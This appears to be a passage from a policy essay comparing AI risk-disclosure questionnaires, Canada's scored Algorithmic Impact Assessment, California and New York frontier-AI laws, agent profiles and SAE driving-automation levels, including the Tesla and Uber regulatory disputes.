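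The answers are hard to combine into a single score. Sherman and Eisenberg (2024) considered doing this for their own disclosure form in *AI Risk Profiles* and found problems with two methods. Counting risks gives a remote danger the same weight as an everyday one, such as a language model that brings racial stereotypes into hiring decisions. Weighting the risks avoids this, but without data on actual harm, the weights are the scorer's opinion. They used a table of ticks instead, which they considered more cautious.

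Supporters of structured questions sometimes overlook that extra information helps only a reader who can use it. A developer asking whether a law applies to it needs only a yes or no. The case for questions is strongest when the reader has to make a choice that the lawmaker could not foresee, such as which of two exam-marking systems to buy.

### How to write a good question

If asked "Do you assess your system for fairness?", the maker of the hiring agent described earlier could truthfully answer "yes" even if its only assessment was one employee looking at a spreadsheet once. Several proposals suggest better ways to ask.

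A good question should ask for one thing that the developer is in a position to know. For the hiring agent, "fairness" might become "Does it reject older applicants more often than younger ones?" Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025) took this idea furthest in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*. They broke down the documentation of 240 widely used open-source AI projects into 217 items, each answering one specific question. They merged items that differed only in name and split items that combined several facts. Few developers would willingly fill in 217 fields, so Yang and colleagues also estimated, from how often projects reported each item, which ones to complete first and how many are enough. But this method gives a low priority to whatever developers already tend to leave out, unless somebody adjusts the weights.

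A structured question should also require an answer that could be wrong. *A Sketched Proposal for Interrogatory, Low-Friction Model Cards*, a rough draft posted online, is designed to prevent flattering generalities. Its required fields include at least three concrete unsafe uses, with reasons, and at least one setting in which the model performs worse than a baseline. Almost every model does worse than a simpler alternative in some setting, so a developer that leaves this field empty either hasn't looked for one or has chosen not to disclose it.

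Readers can compare two developers' answers only if both measured the same thing. Sherman and Eisenberg, who work at the AI governance company Credo AI, use nine fixed categories of risk, including privacy, security, fairness and bias, and misuse. For each category, their form shows whether the risk applies and whether the developer has done anything about it. Because "mitigated" means nothing without a reference point, they define it relative to a hypothetical model trained only for performance. A developer answering the hiring question would then report what share of applicants over 55, and what share of younger ones, the agent rejects on a named test set.

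Reported numbers also need evidence. Under the sketched proposal, developers would attach to every performance claim the version of the dataset, the version of the test script and a "run hash", a short code that identifies the exact test run. With these and the public test data that Mitchell and colleagues wanted, an auditor could trace how each number was produced. The draft estimates that a first card would take four to ten hours, or up to 20 if the developer still had to work out results by group, and that each update would take about an hour. This is a guess, because nobody has tried the proposal. An auditor also couldn't tell from these records whether the developer ran twenty tests and published only the best one.

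Finally, the form should allow "not tested" as an answer. Without it, a developer with no results must leave a blank or write something vague. The hiring agent's maker had no results for disabled applicants, and a buyer who knows this can ask for a test or run one. The form should keep "not tested" separate from "not applicable" and "we will not disclose this", because the reader should respond differently to each. The full question might read: "What share of applicants over 55, and of younger applicants, did the agent reject on this public test set? Give the dataset version and a link to the script, or write 'not tested'."

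Who fills in the form also matters. Sherman and Eisenberg wrote profiles of five products, including Anthropic's Claude and the image generator Midjourney, from public information alone. This let them include facts that a developer would have left out to protect its reputation. But a developer knows about risks and test results that outsiders never see, so Sherman and Eisenberg expected the fullest profiles to combine public information with the developer's own.

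### A working questionnaire without levels

The largest international questionnaire of this kind comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. They agreed on a voluntary code of conduct that lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework that lets companies publicly describe what they do about each action. The framework does not classify companies based on their answers.

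The first version of the HAIP questionnaire had 39 mostly open questions and left too much to the person answering. One item, reproduced in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), covered the use of risk metrics, channels for reporting incidents and rewards for people who report them. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which drew general statements that a policy existed. Bogen and colleagues recommended a mix of structured and open questions, with guidance for each kind of company.

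The OECD's *HIROSHIMA AI PROCESS VOLUNTARY REPORTING FRAMEWORK V2.0*, launched in May 2026, moved in this direction. It has seven sections with 31 numbered questions, most of which have tick boxes and space for an explanation. Respondents first choose their role as model developer, application developer or deployer (an organization that puts a system to use). The form marks which questions suit each role, so a hospital that buys a model can skip questions about where its training data came from.

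Some of the questions are good by the standards above. In one, organizations report whether they develop or use AI agents and, if so, which controls they apply, such as limits on the tools an agent may use or a way to interrupt it. A good form lets respondents honestly leave an answer blank, and the option "Not currently implemented" comes close to that. The first question has a box for companies that set dangerous-capability thresholds, so a questionnaire can collect information about levels without assigning any.

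Other parts of the form remain weak. A company can tick "Internal red teaming" (its own staff attacking a system to find flaws) whether they spent a year on it or an afternoon. No question requires a test result. The form also covers organizations rather than products, so an employer choosing between two AI hiring agents would learn about their makers' practices but very little about the agents.

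According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organization must answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least once a year. OECD staff check that the organization is eligible, that no answer is missing and that the links work, but they don't assess the substance of the answers.

By the end of November 2026, the OECD's public list had 35 reports from that year, up from 25 in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had reported in both years, and Cohere reported for the first time in 2026. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* names Google in the first group to answer in 2025. The list also includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in Korea, but it has no reports from Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. When the new version of the form came out,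 the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organizations that had pledged to use it. Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among them, but neither had a 2026 report on the list by the end of November. A voluntary form can therefore draw reports from most of the leading American developers, but it cannot require them from the others.

### What an answer obliges anyone to do

The main objection to questionnaires is that an answer by itself doesn't oblige anyone to do anything. A company can publish a statement that it has no plan for incidents and carry on as before. Under the Hiroshima framework, an organization that gives false answers, or acts contrary to its answers, risks only removal from a web page. Supporters reply that published answers have force because courts, buyers and rivals can use them.

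According to Canellas and Haga, a designer may be liable if scientists knew at the time of an accident that such accidents were systematically linked to the absence of a precaution, and the designer had not taken it. A published answer can help show in court that the company knew too. If the hiring agent's maker has written that the agent rejects people over 55 more often than recruiters do, a rejected applicant of 60 has useful evidence.

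But disclosure can also protect the company. After Walter Huang died in 2018, when his Tesla hit a highway barrier, Tesla argued that it had broken no promise because he was well aware that its Autopilot system was not perfect. Canellas and Haga reject this defence because research had long predicted such accidents. A company that had published many warnings could still use this defence against its customers. It would work less well against the job applicant, who never agreed to anything. The prospect of a lawsuit also gives developers a reason to answer vaguely.

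Buyers probably have the most immediate power, since they can copy an answer into a contract and make it binding. If the hiring agent's maker promises that a recruiter will reopen any disputed rejection within 30 days, the employer can demand its money back when this doesn't happen. Sherman and Eisenberg wrote their profiles partly for corporate purchasing staff, and Bogen and colleagues suggested that governments and large customers could favour suppliers with informative reports. This is not yet common practice. Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people in the AI community, and about half had heard of the Hiroshima framework without knowing it in detail. Companies that use AI built by others were often unaware that the reports could help them choose. A person using a free chatbot also can't insist on contract terms the way a large bank or a health ministry can.

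The best-supported argument for structured questions is that they make companies easier to compare. Papadatos (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria from established risk management. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The companies had written these documents in their own formats, so scoring them amounted to filling in a questionnaire on the companies' behalf. A common form would have saved much of that work. Companies also seem to expect comparison to matter, since some that had answered the Hiroshima questions objected when researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed ranking the reports. A low score still has no consequence beyond embarrassment, although Papadatos notes that new legislation increasingly builds such frameworks into reporting duties.

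The reply therefore works best for ordinary products with informed buyers, and for harms that leave somebody able to sue. It works badly for the dangers that worry frontier developers most, such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Buyers have little reason to pay more to protect strangers from these, and compensation after a disaster on that scale would come too late. A developer could satisfy a questionnaire by truthfully reporting that its model can break into well-defended systems and that it has no adequate safeguards. OpenAI's Critical level, by contrast, required the company to put safeguards in place.

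## The case for combining the two

A lawmaker who wants both the detail of a questionnaire and the consequences attached to a level can let the answers determine the level. Canada's government does this for its own automated decisions. California, New York and the EU do the reverse, using a threshold to determine who has to answer. Some proposals make the label more descriptive by grading a system on several short scales or by naming its level after the user's role.

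### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support a decision about a member of the public, such as whether to grant a work permit. The requirement dates from 2019. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers any decision that could affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests, even if the software only advises an officer.

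The Secretariat, the central agency that runs the scheme, says in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* that the current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to reduce it. Most of the typical questions in this table come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | A typical question |
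|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Could criminals have a special interest in exploiting the system? |
| System | 9 | 17 | Is there a non-automated alternative if it fails for a long time? |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Will it keep learning while in use? |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Does the decision concern health, benefits, immigration, employment or policing? |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | How long could the effects last? |
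| Data | 16 | 55 | Does the system use personal information? |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Which outside groups did you consult? |
| Other safeguards | 37 | 67 | Can people challenge the decision? |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** | |

The points from the risk questions make up the raw impact score. The mitigation points count only if the department earns at least 80% of them, which means 62 out of 77. The tool then takes 15% off the raw score. Below 62 points it takes off nothing. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attaches duties to each level, and its 2023 text includes these:

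| Level | Score | Expert review | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (little or no impact) | Up to 25% | None | The system | Nobody |
| 2 (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system | Nobody |
| 3 (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | The department's most senior official |
| 4 (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

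From Level 2, departments must also post a notice that they use the system and explain any refusal to the person concerned. From Level 3, they need a plan for when the system breaks down. Duties at every level include testing for bias, consulting lawyers and telling people how to appeal.

The deduction can change which rules a project must follow. Suppose a project has a raw score of 90, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level 3. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it drops to Level 2, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. With 61 points, it stays at Level 3. The deduction can never lower a project by more than one level, so good paperwork can't get a very dangerous system rated as harmless. But a department with 30 mitigation points gets no better score for earning another 20.

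Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publish the final results. Even after putting the required measures in place, a department can change the level only by completing a new assessment with updated information.

### A benefits sorter, scored twice

One of the published examples is Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, about a model that sorts old unemployment insurance claims awaiting recalculation. The model predicts whether recalculating each claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the department can close the claims in the last group. The department reported 90% accuracy in identifying that group. It estimated that claimants whom the model wrongly put there would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900.

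| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| The project is in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent lawsuits | 3 |
| The decision concerns social assistance | 1 |
| The system replaces a human decision | 3 |
| The effects are reversible and brief | 2 |
| There is little or no impact on rights, health, economic interests or the environment (1 point each) | 4 |
| The system uses personal information | 4 |
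| It uses that information in decisions about the same people | 2 |
| The data come from several sources | 4 |
| The data have a low security classification, and the government controls and collected them | 4 |
| **Raw impact score** | **27** |

The project also earned 27 mitigation points for measures such as recording every decision and letting staff override the system, but that was too few for the deduction. An earlier version of the tool, with a different maximum score, put the project at Level 2, so the department had to get an expert review and post a notice.

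The department later assessed a very similar model with a newer version of the tool. This second set of *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows a higher raw score, 30, but a lower level, Level 1, with no review and no notice. The level fell mainly because the maximum score had changed. The maximum was apparently 126 by then, the figure in an older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, and 30 is 24% of that.

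The department also changed its answer to the question about public scrutiny and lawsuits, from "yes" in the first assessment to "no" in the second. Another "yes" would have raised the score to 33, or 26%, and put the model at Level 2. The published results give no reason for the change. The department may have had a good one, since people pay less attention to old claims once a backlog shrinks. But the question is a matter of opinion, and whether an outside expert would look at the system depended on the answer.

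The written answers also got worse. In the second assessment, the department pasted the same paragraph about reducing its backlog into the boxes meant for explaining why the model had little effect on people's rights, equality or privacy. It also left out the estimate of what a mistake would cost a claimant. None of this affected the score, because the points depend on the options a department ticks, not its explanations.

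### How departments have used it

Departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department, according to *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), a report for the research group World Privacy Forum. Earlier that year, researchers writing in The Conversation had counted only 18 in five years (*The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*).

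These numbers look small next to the federal AI register, which Canada published in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, counted 409 systems in it from 42 institutions. But the two figures can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because the register includes research and early trials (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025), whereas the directive covers only working systems that affect decisions about people. Das and colleagues found that 86% of the registered systems were for internal use, but an internal tool may still need an assessment if it helps an officer decide a case.

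In 2021, the government's own reviewers also warned in an unpublished report that the directive was too narrow and could damage public trust, according to Reevely (2021), in *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk 'damaging public trust'*.

Two officials who oversee the tool told Kaye that the quality of the assessments varied but had improved. Computing departments had often filled in the early ones without help from people who understood the law or the social effects. Assessments were better when lawyers and subject specialists took part, and when departments consulted the officials' team, which they don't have to do.

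The best evidence for Canada's approach is that outsiders have used the answers. William Tao, an immigration lawyer who has criticized the process, was surprised when the immigration department (IRCC) published an analysis by sex and age along with an assessment of a tool for sorting work permit applications. These documents helped him and other lawyers discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorized applicants, which a level alone would not have shown them. The department is not always so open. In one assessment, it reported a raw score of 52 and Level 2 but added that the system's rules may have to stay secret to protect the integrity of immigration (IRCC, 2023).

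Das and colleagues found that the register, which has no scoring, left out much of what an affected person would need. Its entries described technical capabilities and efficiency gains but included little about staff training, uncertainty or the judgement that officials still exercise. Das and colleagues, who studied only the entries and not the systems, concluded that a reader could see the systems but not contest them. The Algorithmic Impact Assessment is better on some of these subjects because it has specific questions about appeals, overrides and the officer's role.

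### Thresholds that decide who answers

Canada's method suits a government assessing its own software. Laws for private frontier developers have mostly used a simpler method, which requires developers above a threshold to make a list of specified disclosures.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A covered developer that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

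Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, covering basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce such risks, protect unreleased models from theft and govern internal use of those models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. They send the state regular summaries of the risks from that internal use.

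California's SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

New York's RAISE Act is very similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that it has the same computing threshold. The amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The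 maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. Its attorney general can sue large developers for missing or false reports, but members of the public can't, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. A new office in the state's financial regulator will administer the law. It can also accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own (Davis Polk's *New York joins California*).

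The EU's Model Documentation Form is part of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires documentation, and the form is a ready-made way to provide it. The form applies to models trained with much less computation than those the American laws cover, because a model can count as general-purpose at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of California's threshold. The developer of the imaginary model with 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations would have to document it in Europe but would have no duties under California's law.

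The European and American lists also differ in content and audience.

| Item | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Model Documentation Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | In a public report | In a public report | For regulators and for companies that build on the model |
| Training data | Not required | Not required | Types, sources, amounts, selection, and checks for bias or unsuitable material, mostly for regulators on request |
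| Catastrophic risk | Public summary of assessments, from large developers | Public summary of assessments, from large developers | Not in the form; developers of models with systemic risk report on this separately |

Neither list would satisfy every reader. A Californian worried about cyberattacks gets a public summary of the risks, and a European company building on a model gets technical details it needs to do so safely. Someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on their photographs learns little from these disclosures, though the AI Act and a separate California law, which CalMatters describes in its digest of SB 53, do require some public information about training data.

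SB 53 partly addresses the objection that disclosure has no consequences. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide that a model has reached a dangerous capability, so each company's own capability levels become part of what it discloses. The state can fine a company that does not follow its framework, so a promise to add a safeguard at a certain threshold is no longer entirely voluntary. The company can still change the promise if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

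California's fines are small for large developers. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, whereas the AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California also dropped earlier, stronger proposals that would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for certain systems, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

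SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't give the state a general power to stop a release. A developer could report a serious risk, follow its own framework and release the model anyway. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three federal proposals from late 2026 that would change this. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

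The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would set the strictest rule before a release, requiring developers of advanced models to get approval first. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model but sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months. None of the three is law. All three would make developers' answers grounds for a decision, as a level scheme does at its strictest.

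### Several scales instead of one

A threshold and a list still leave the public with no short description of a system. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel propose one in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). They grade an agent on four separate scales and call the combined result its "agentic profile". They apply it to systems as different as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, and Waymo's cars. Here are rough profiles of the hiring agent described earlier and of a driverless taxi:

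| Scale | What it measures | Hiring agent | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How far it acts without human direction | Fairly high: it rejects applicants alone | High |
| Efficacy | How much it can change its surroundings | Medium: it affects people's careers, but only through software | High: it moves a heavy vehicle among people |
| Goal complexity | How complicated its goals are and how many steps it must plan | Low: it scores and sorts | Medium |
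| Generality | How many kinds of task it can do | Low | Low |

The profile helps because different grades call for different precautions. High efficacy is a reason to limit what an agent can access. High generality makes testing harder, since no set of tests can cover everything the agent might do. A single scale would have to average the grades, so a highly autonomous agent with almost no power to act might get the same score as a powerful one that asks permission at each step. Four scales with five grades each allow 5⁴, or 625, profiles, but each profile still fits on one line.

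Using four scales also creates more boundaries to dispute. If two competent assessors would disagree about one system in ten on each scale, and the disagreements were independent, they would disagree on at least one scale for about 34% of systems (1 − 0.9⁴). These disagreements matter less if each scale has its own duties. A dispute about generality would then affect only how much testing a developer has to do, whereas a dispute on a single scale puts all the duties in question. The disagreements matter a great deal if a law adds the four grades together, because somebody must then choose the weights.

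A profile also may not describe the people the system affects. The hiring agent's four grades don't show that it rejects older applicants more often, so a buyer would still want the questionnaire answers behind the grades.

For cars, the safety engineer Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University keeps a single short list of modes, but each describes the driver's job. In *assistive* mode, a person drives with help from the car. In *supervised* mode, the car steers and controls its speed while the person watches the road. In *automated* mode, the person can look away, and *autonomous* mode needs no driver. The names directly address Canellas and Haga's complaint about the SAE levels.

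Koopman's modes are still classes, and like level numbers, they leave out operating conditions. Calling a system "supervised" also doesn't show that a person can supervise it well for two hours on an empty motorway. A regulator could fix both problems by attaching a few questions to each mode, about the driver's attention for a supervised system and about roads and weather for an autonomous one.

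### Whether a combination inherits both sets of faults

Critics can object that a combined scheme has the faults of both approaches. Someone has to choose how much each answer counts, and the resulting level may not reflect the real danger. Developers also learn which answers produce which level and tailor theirs to get the level they want, so the answers are less honest than they would be if no score depended on them.

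The complaint about weights is largely right about Canada's tool. In the benefits sorter's assessment, using data from several sources added four points, but replacing a human decision added only three. More than half of the 27 points came from questions about data. Kaye reports that the Secretariat sets the points for a question by judging its importance relative to the others. Reliance on this kind of expert opinion led Sherman and Eisenberg to decide against a single score. Kaye also warns that people can misread such scores or trust them too much.

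The tool's designers reply that a score lets them match the strictness of the requirements to the risk, and that the weights are provisional. They developed the tool publicly, under a licence that lets anyone inspect and reuse it, and have adjusted the scoring as they added questions. This openness makes the weights easier to criticize but doesn't show that they are right. Canada could test them by checking whether systems with higher scores produce more mistakes and more successful appeals.

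The designers have a better reply to the concern about answers written to reach a score. The Government of Canada's online form, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, invites users to run it "as many times as you need". A team can try out answers until the level drops, but it can also see early on that adding an appeals process or consulting disabled users would improve its score, and then make those changes. The scheme is meant to encourage this kind of adjustment, as long as the system changes along with the answers.

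To check the answers and the resulting level, the Canadian government relies mainly on expert review. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers first compare the answers with the evidence to confirm the level. If they find discrepancies, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. The guide suggests allowing one to three months. Data scientists from the foreign ministry, another department of the same government, reviewed the immigration department's work permit tool, according to IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*.

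This check has a serious gap because projects at Level 1 don't need a review. A department that understates its risks just enough to reach Level 1 also avoids the reviewers who would have noticed. A simple remedy would be to review a random sample of Level 1 projects, along with every project that scores within a few points of Level 2.

Another weakness of the instructions is that a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but on risk questions it makes a system look safer when the department doesn't know the answer. The 2025 revision partly addresses this by adding an "unsure" option to some questions about data, with a box for the reason. Giving "unsure" the highest score would encourage departments to find out the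 answer.

The American laws avoid the problem of how to weight the answers because they don't score them. Once a developer is over the threshold, no answer can move it into a class with lighter rules, so it has less reason to give misleading answers, though it may still want to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits. California's law therefore makes it illegal for a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protects employees from retaliation for reporting such risks. An employee who has seen the test results is better placed than any outside reader to notice a false summary.

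A dangerous model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations still falls outside both laws. To address this, California has its Department of Technology recommend updates to the definitions, but the recommendations help only if the legislature acts on them in time.

A combined scheme is easier to correct if the government publishes the answers and points along with the level. For example, anyone can add up the benefits sorter's points and find that a different answer about public scrutiny would have brought in an outside expert. If Canada had published only "Level 1", nobody outside the department could have asked about that answer.

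## How driving automation levels came to be misused

Under SAE's J3016 standard, the carmaker assigns a driving automation level according to what it intends the feature to do. The level involves no calculation that an outsider could redo, as they could for a Canadian impact level.

### The design-intent rule

SAE International states in the standard that no set of tests could conclusively identify a feature's level. A test can show that a car stopped at a red light, but not whether the engineers were relying on the driver to stop it. The level describes the maker's "production design intent", meaning how the finished feature is meant to divide the driving between car and person.

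This has some odd-looking results. A Level 5 feature is still Level 5 after it meets a road it can't handle, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the person supposed to take over. A prototype that engineers are developing to drive without a human is Level 4 even while a test driver watches it constantly, and SAE calls it "incorrect" to classify it as Level 2 because of the test driver.

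SAE also rules out fractions such as 2.5, and it says that nobody should conclude from a level that a feature is unsafe.

These rules suit engineers who are working on the same design and have no reason to mislead each other. A regulator who uses the levels has to find out what a company intends, and the company may avoid expensive duties by understating its intentions.

### Uber's supervised test cars

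California has regulated the testing of autonomous vehicles under a 2012 statute that defines the technology by its capability to drive without a human controlling or monitoring it. In 2016 Uber tested what it called self-driving cars on the state's roads without complying with the testing rules. Each car had a human driver who was supposed to monitor it, so Uber could argue that the car could not yet drive unmonitored and that the law therefore didn't apply.

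In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2021) recalls why he rejected the reading that the law doesn't cover a car with a monitoring driver. California's rules include a category for testing with a driver, which would be empty under that reading. He suggests that a car can be capable of driving itself before it can do so safely, much as some children can drive, but not safely.

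The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later amended its definition of a test vehicle to cover technology that performs the whole driving task when engaged but needs a test driver or remote operator to supervise it continuously (California DMV, 2018). Ordinary driver assistance stayed outside the rules. Whether the rules covered a supervised car therefore depended on whether it was an unfinished automated vehicle or had a finished driver-assistance system, a difference a passenger might not notice.

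### Tesla's two descriptions of one feature

Tesla sells a feature called Full Self-Driving (FSD) as an optional extra. By late 2020 a few customers were trying an unfinished "beta" version that could drive on city streets. Tesla described it to California's DMV as Level 2, which kept it outside the state's testing rules. Hawkins reported in The Verge that more than 60 other companies had permits to operate test vehicles in the state at the time. Meanwhile, Tesla told customers on its website that the system was designed to make short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

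William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman argued in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021) that Tesla's website described a Level 4 feature under SAE's definition. In their reading, the reference to whole trips meant that the system drove on a sustained basis, and "almost all circumstances" described the conditions in which it would operate. If the person had nothing to do, the car must also handle its own failures. The word "designed" showed that Tesla intended the feature to work this way. Supervision during the beta did not affect the level, because SAE classifies a test car by what the finished feature should do. Even if Tesla expected owners to take over after a failure, the feature would be Level 3, which California also regulated.

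Smith noticed that California's regulations at the time cited an older edition of J3016, which lacked the sentence about test drivers. He therefore argued from the purpose of the law rather than from SAE's text, and distinguished the level at which a system functions today from the level its developer hopes it will reach. He agreed with Tesla that FSD functioned as Level 2, but argued that the state had written its testing rules for systems that still need supervision while their developers work toward a higher level.

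In 2016 Smith distinguished Tesla from Uber because Tesla did not call its cars self-driving and its customers were driving to get somewhere, while Uber's cars were on the road to develop the technology. By 2021 Tesla was using the term "self-driving" and giving unfinished software to selected customers, with a warning that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Tesla told them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act immediately. California law requires much the same of test drivers.

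The two analyses also differ on what Tesla was doing wrong. Smith thought that Tesla had in effect designated its chosen customers as test drivers, so it should have followed the testing rules. Widen and Koopman had already answered that kind of argument by pointing out that, under the regulations, a designated driver operates the manufacturer's cars, not his own. On their reading, Tesla was deploying an autonomous vehicle to the public, which required a different permit.

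Tesla maintained that its cars were not fully autonomous and that FSD required a human driver. According to Teslarati's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving regulation process to be further examined by California DMV*, California had left the company out of its testing programme because of this requirement. Tesla could also have pointed out that SAE assigns levels to features, so a future driverless version might count as a separate feature with its own level.

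But Tesla's lawyers later made an argument that is hard to reconcile with this. Defending the company against a charge of false advertising in June 2024, they said that full self-driving "capabilities" meant what the cars would be able to do after future software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). This reasonably answers the charge that Tesla had exaggerated what the cars could already do, but it is also close to a statement of Level 4 design intent.

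*Is Tesla Full Self Driving Level 2, or Level 4?* (Koopman, 2021) had predicted the difficulty. If Tesla did not intend the feature to work without supervision, its advertising could mislead buyers. If Tesla did intend this, SAE's rule made the feature Level 4, and the company needed to tell regulators so. Widen and Koopman seem right about the 2021 text of the standard, but Smith's argument is stronger legally because it doesn't depend on which edition California had cited.

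### The advertising case

In January 2022 the DMV was reconsidering its view that the beta fell outside its rules for autonomous vehicles. But the case it eventually took to a hearing was about advertising. In November 2023 it filed accusations against Tesla's licences to make and sell cars, citing the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and the website's promise that the driver would not need to do anything.

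Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since the company began using them, in 2014 and 2016, and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing. It also claimed a free-speech right to use them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). Its lawyers added that Tesla had told drivers in numerous disclosures to supervise the car.

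After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found against Tesla and proposed suspending its manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December, the DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer licence could be suspended. Tesla had already renamed its other driver-assistance product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

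On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had used the name for more than a decade and dropped it about two months after the state made its dealer licence depend on doing so.

Tesla asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the whole order, which it called "deeply flawed" (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). In its complaint, dated 13 February, Tesla argued that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. The judge had written that the DMV could act against deceptive advertising without evidence that the advertising had deceived anyone.

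Private lawsuits have had mixed results. In August 2025 a federal judge let a limited group of California customers sue Tesla together over its claims about self-driving. An appeals court threw out that order on 16 October 2026 (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026), and the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

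A Florida jury was harder on Tesla over a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot. Although the driver had a duty to supervise the system, the jury put 67% of the fault on him and 33% on Tesla, according to the company's quarterly report to investors (Tesla, 2026). It set compensation at $129 million, Tesla's 33% share of which is about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla appealed in March 2026.

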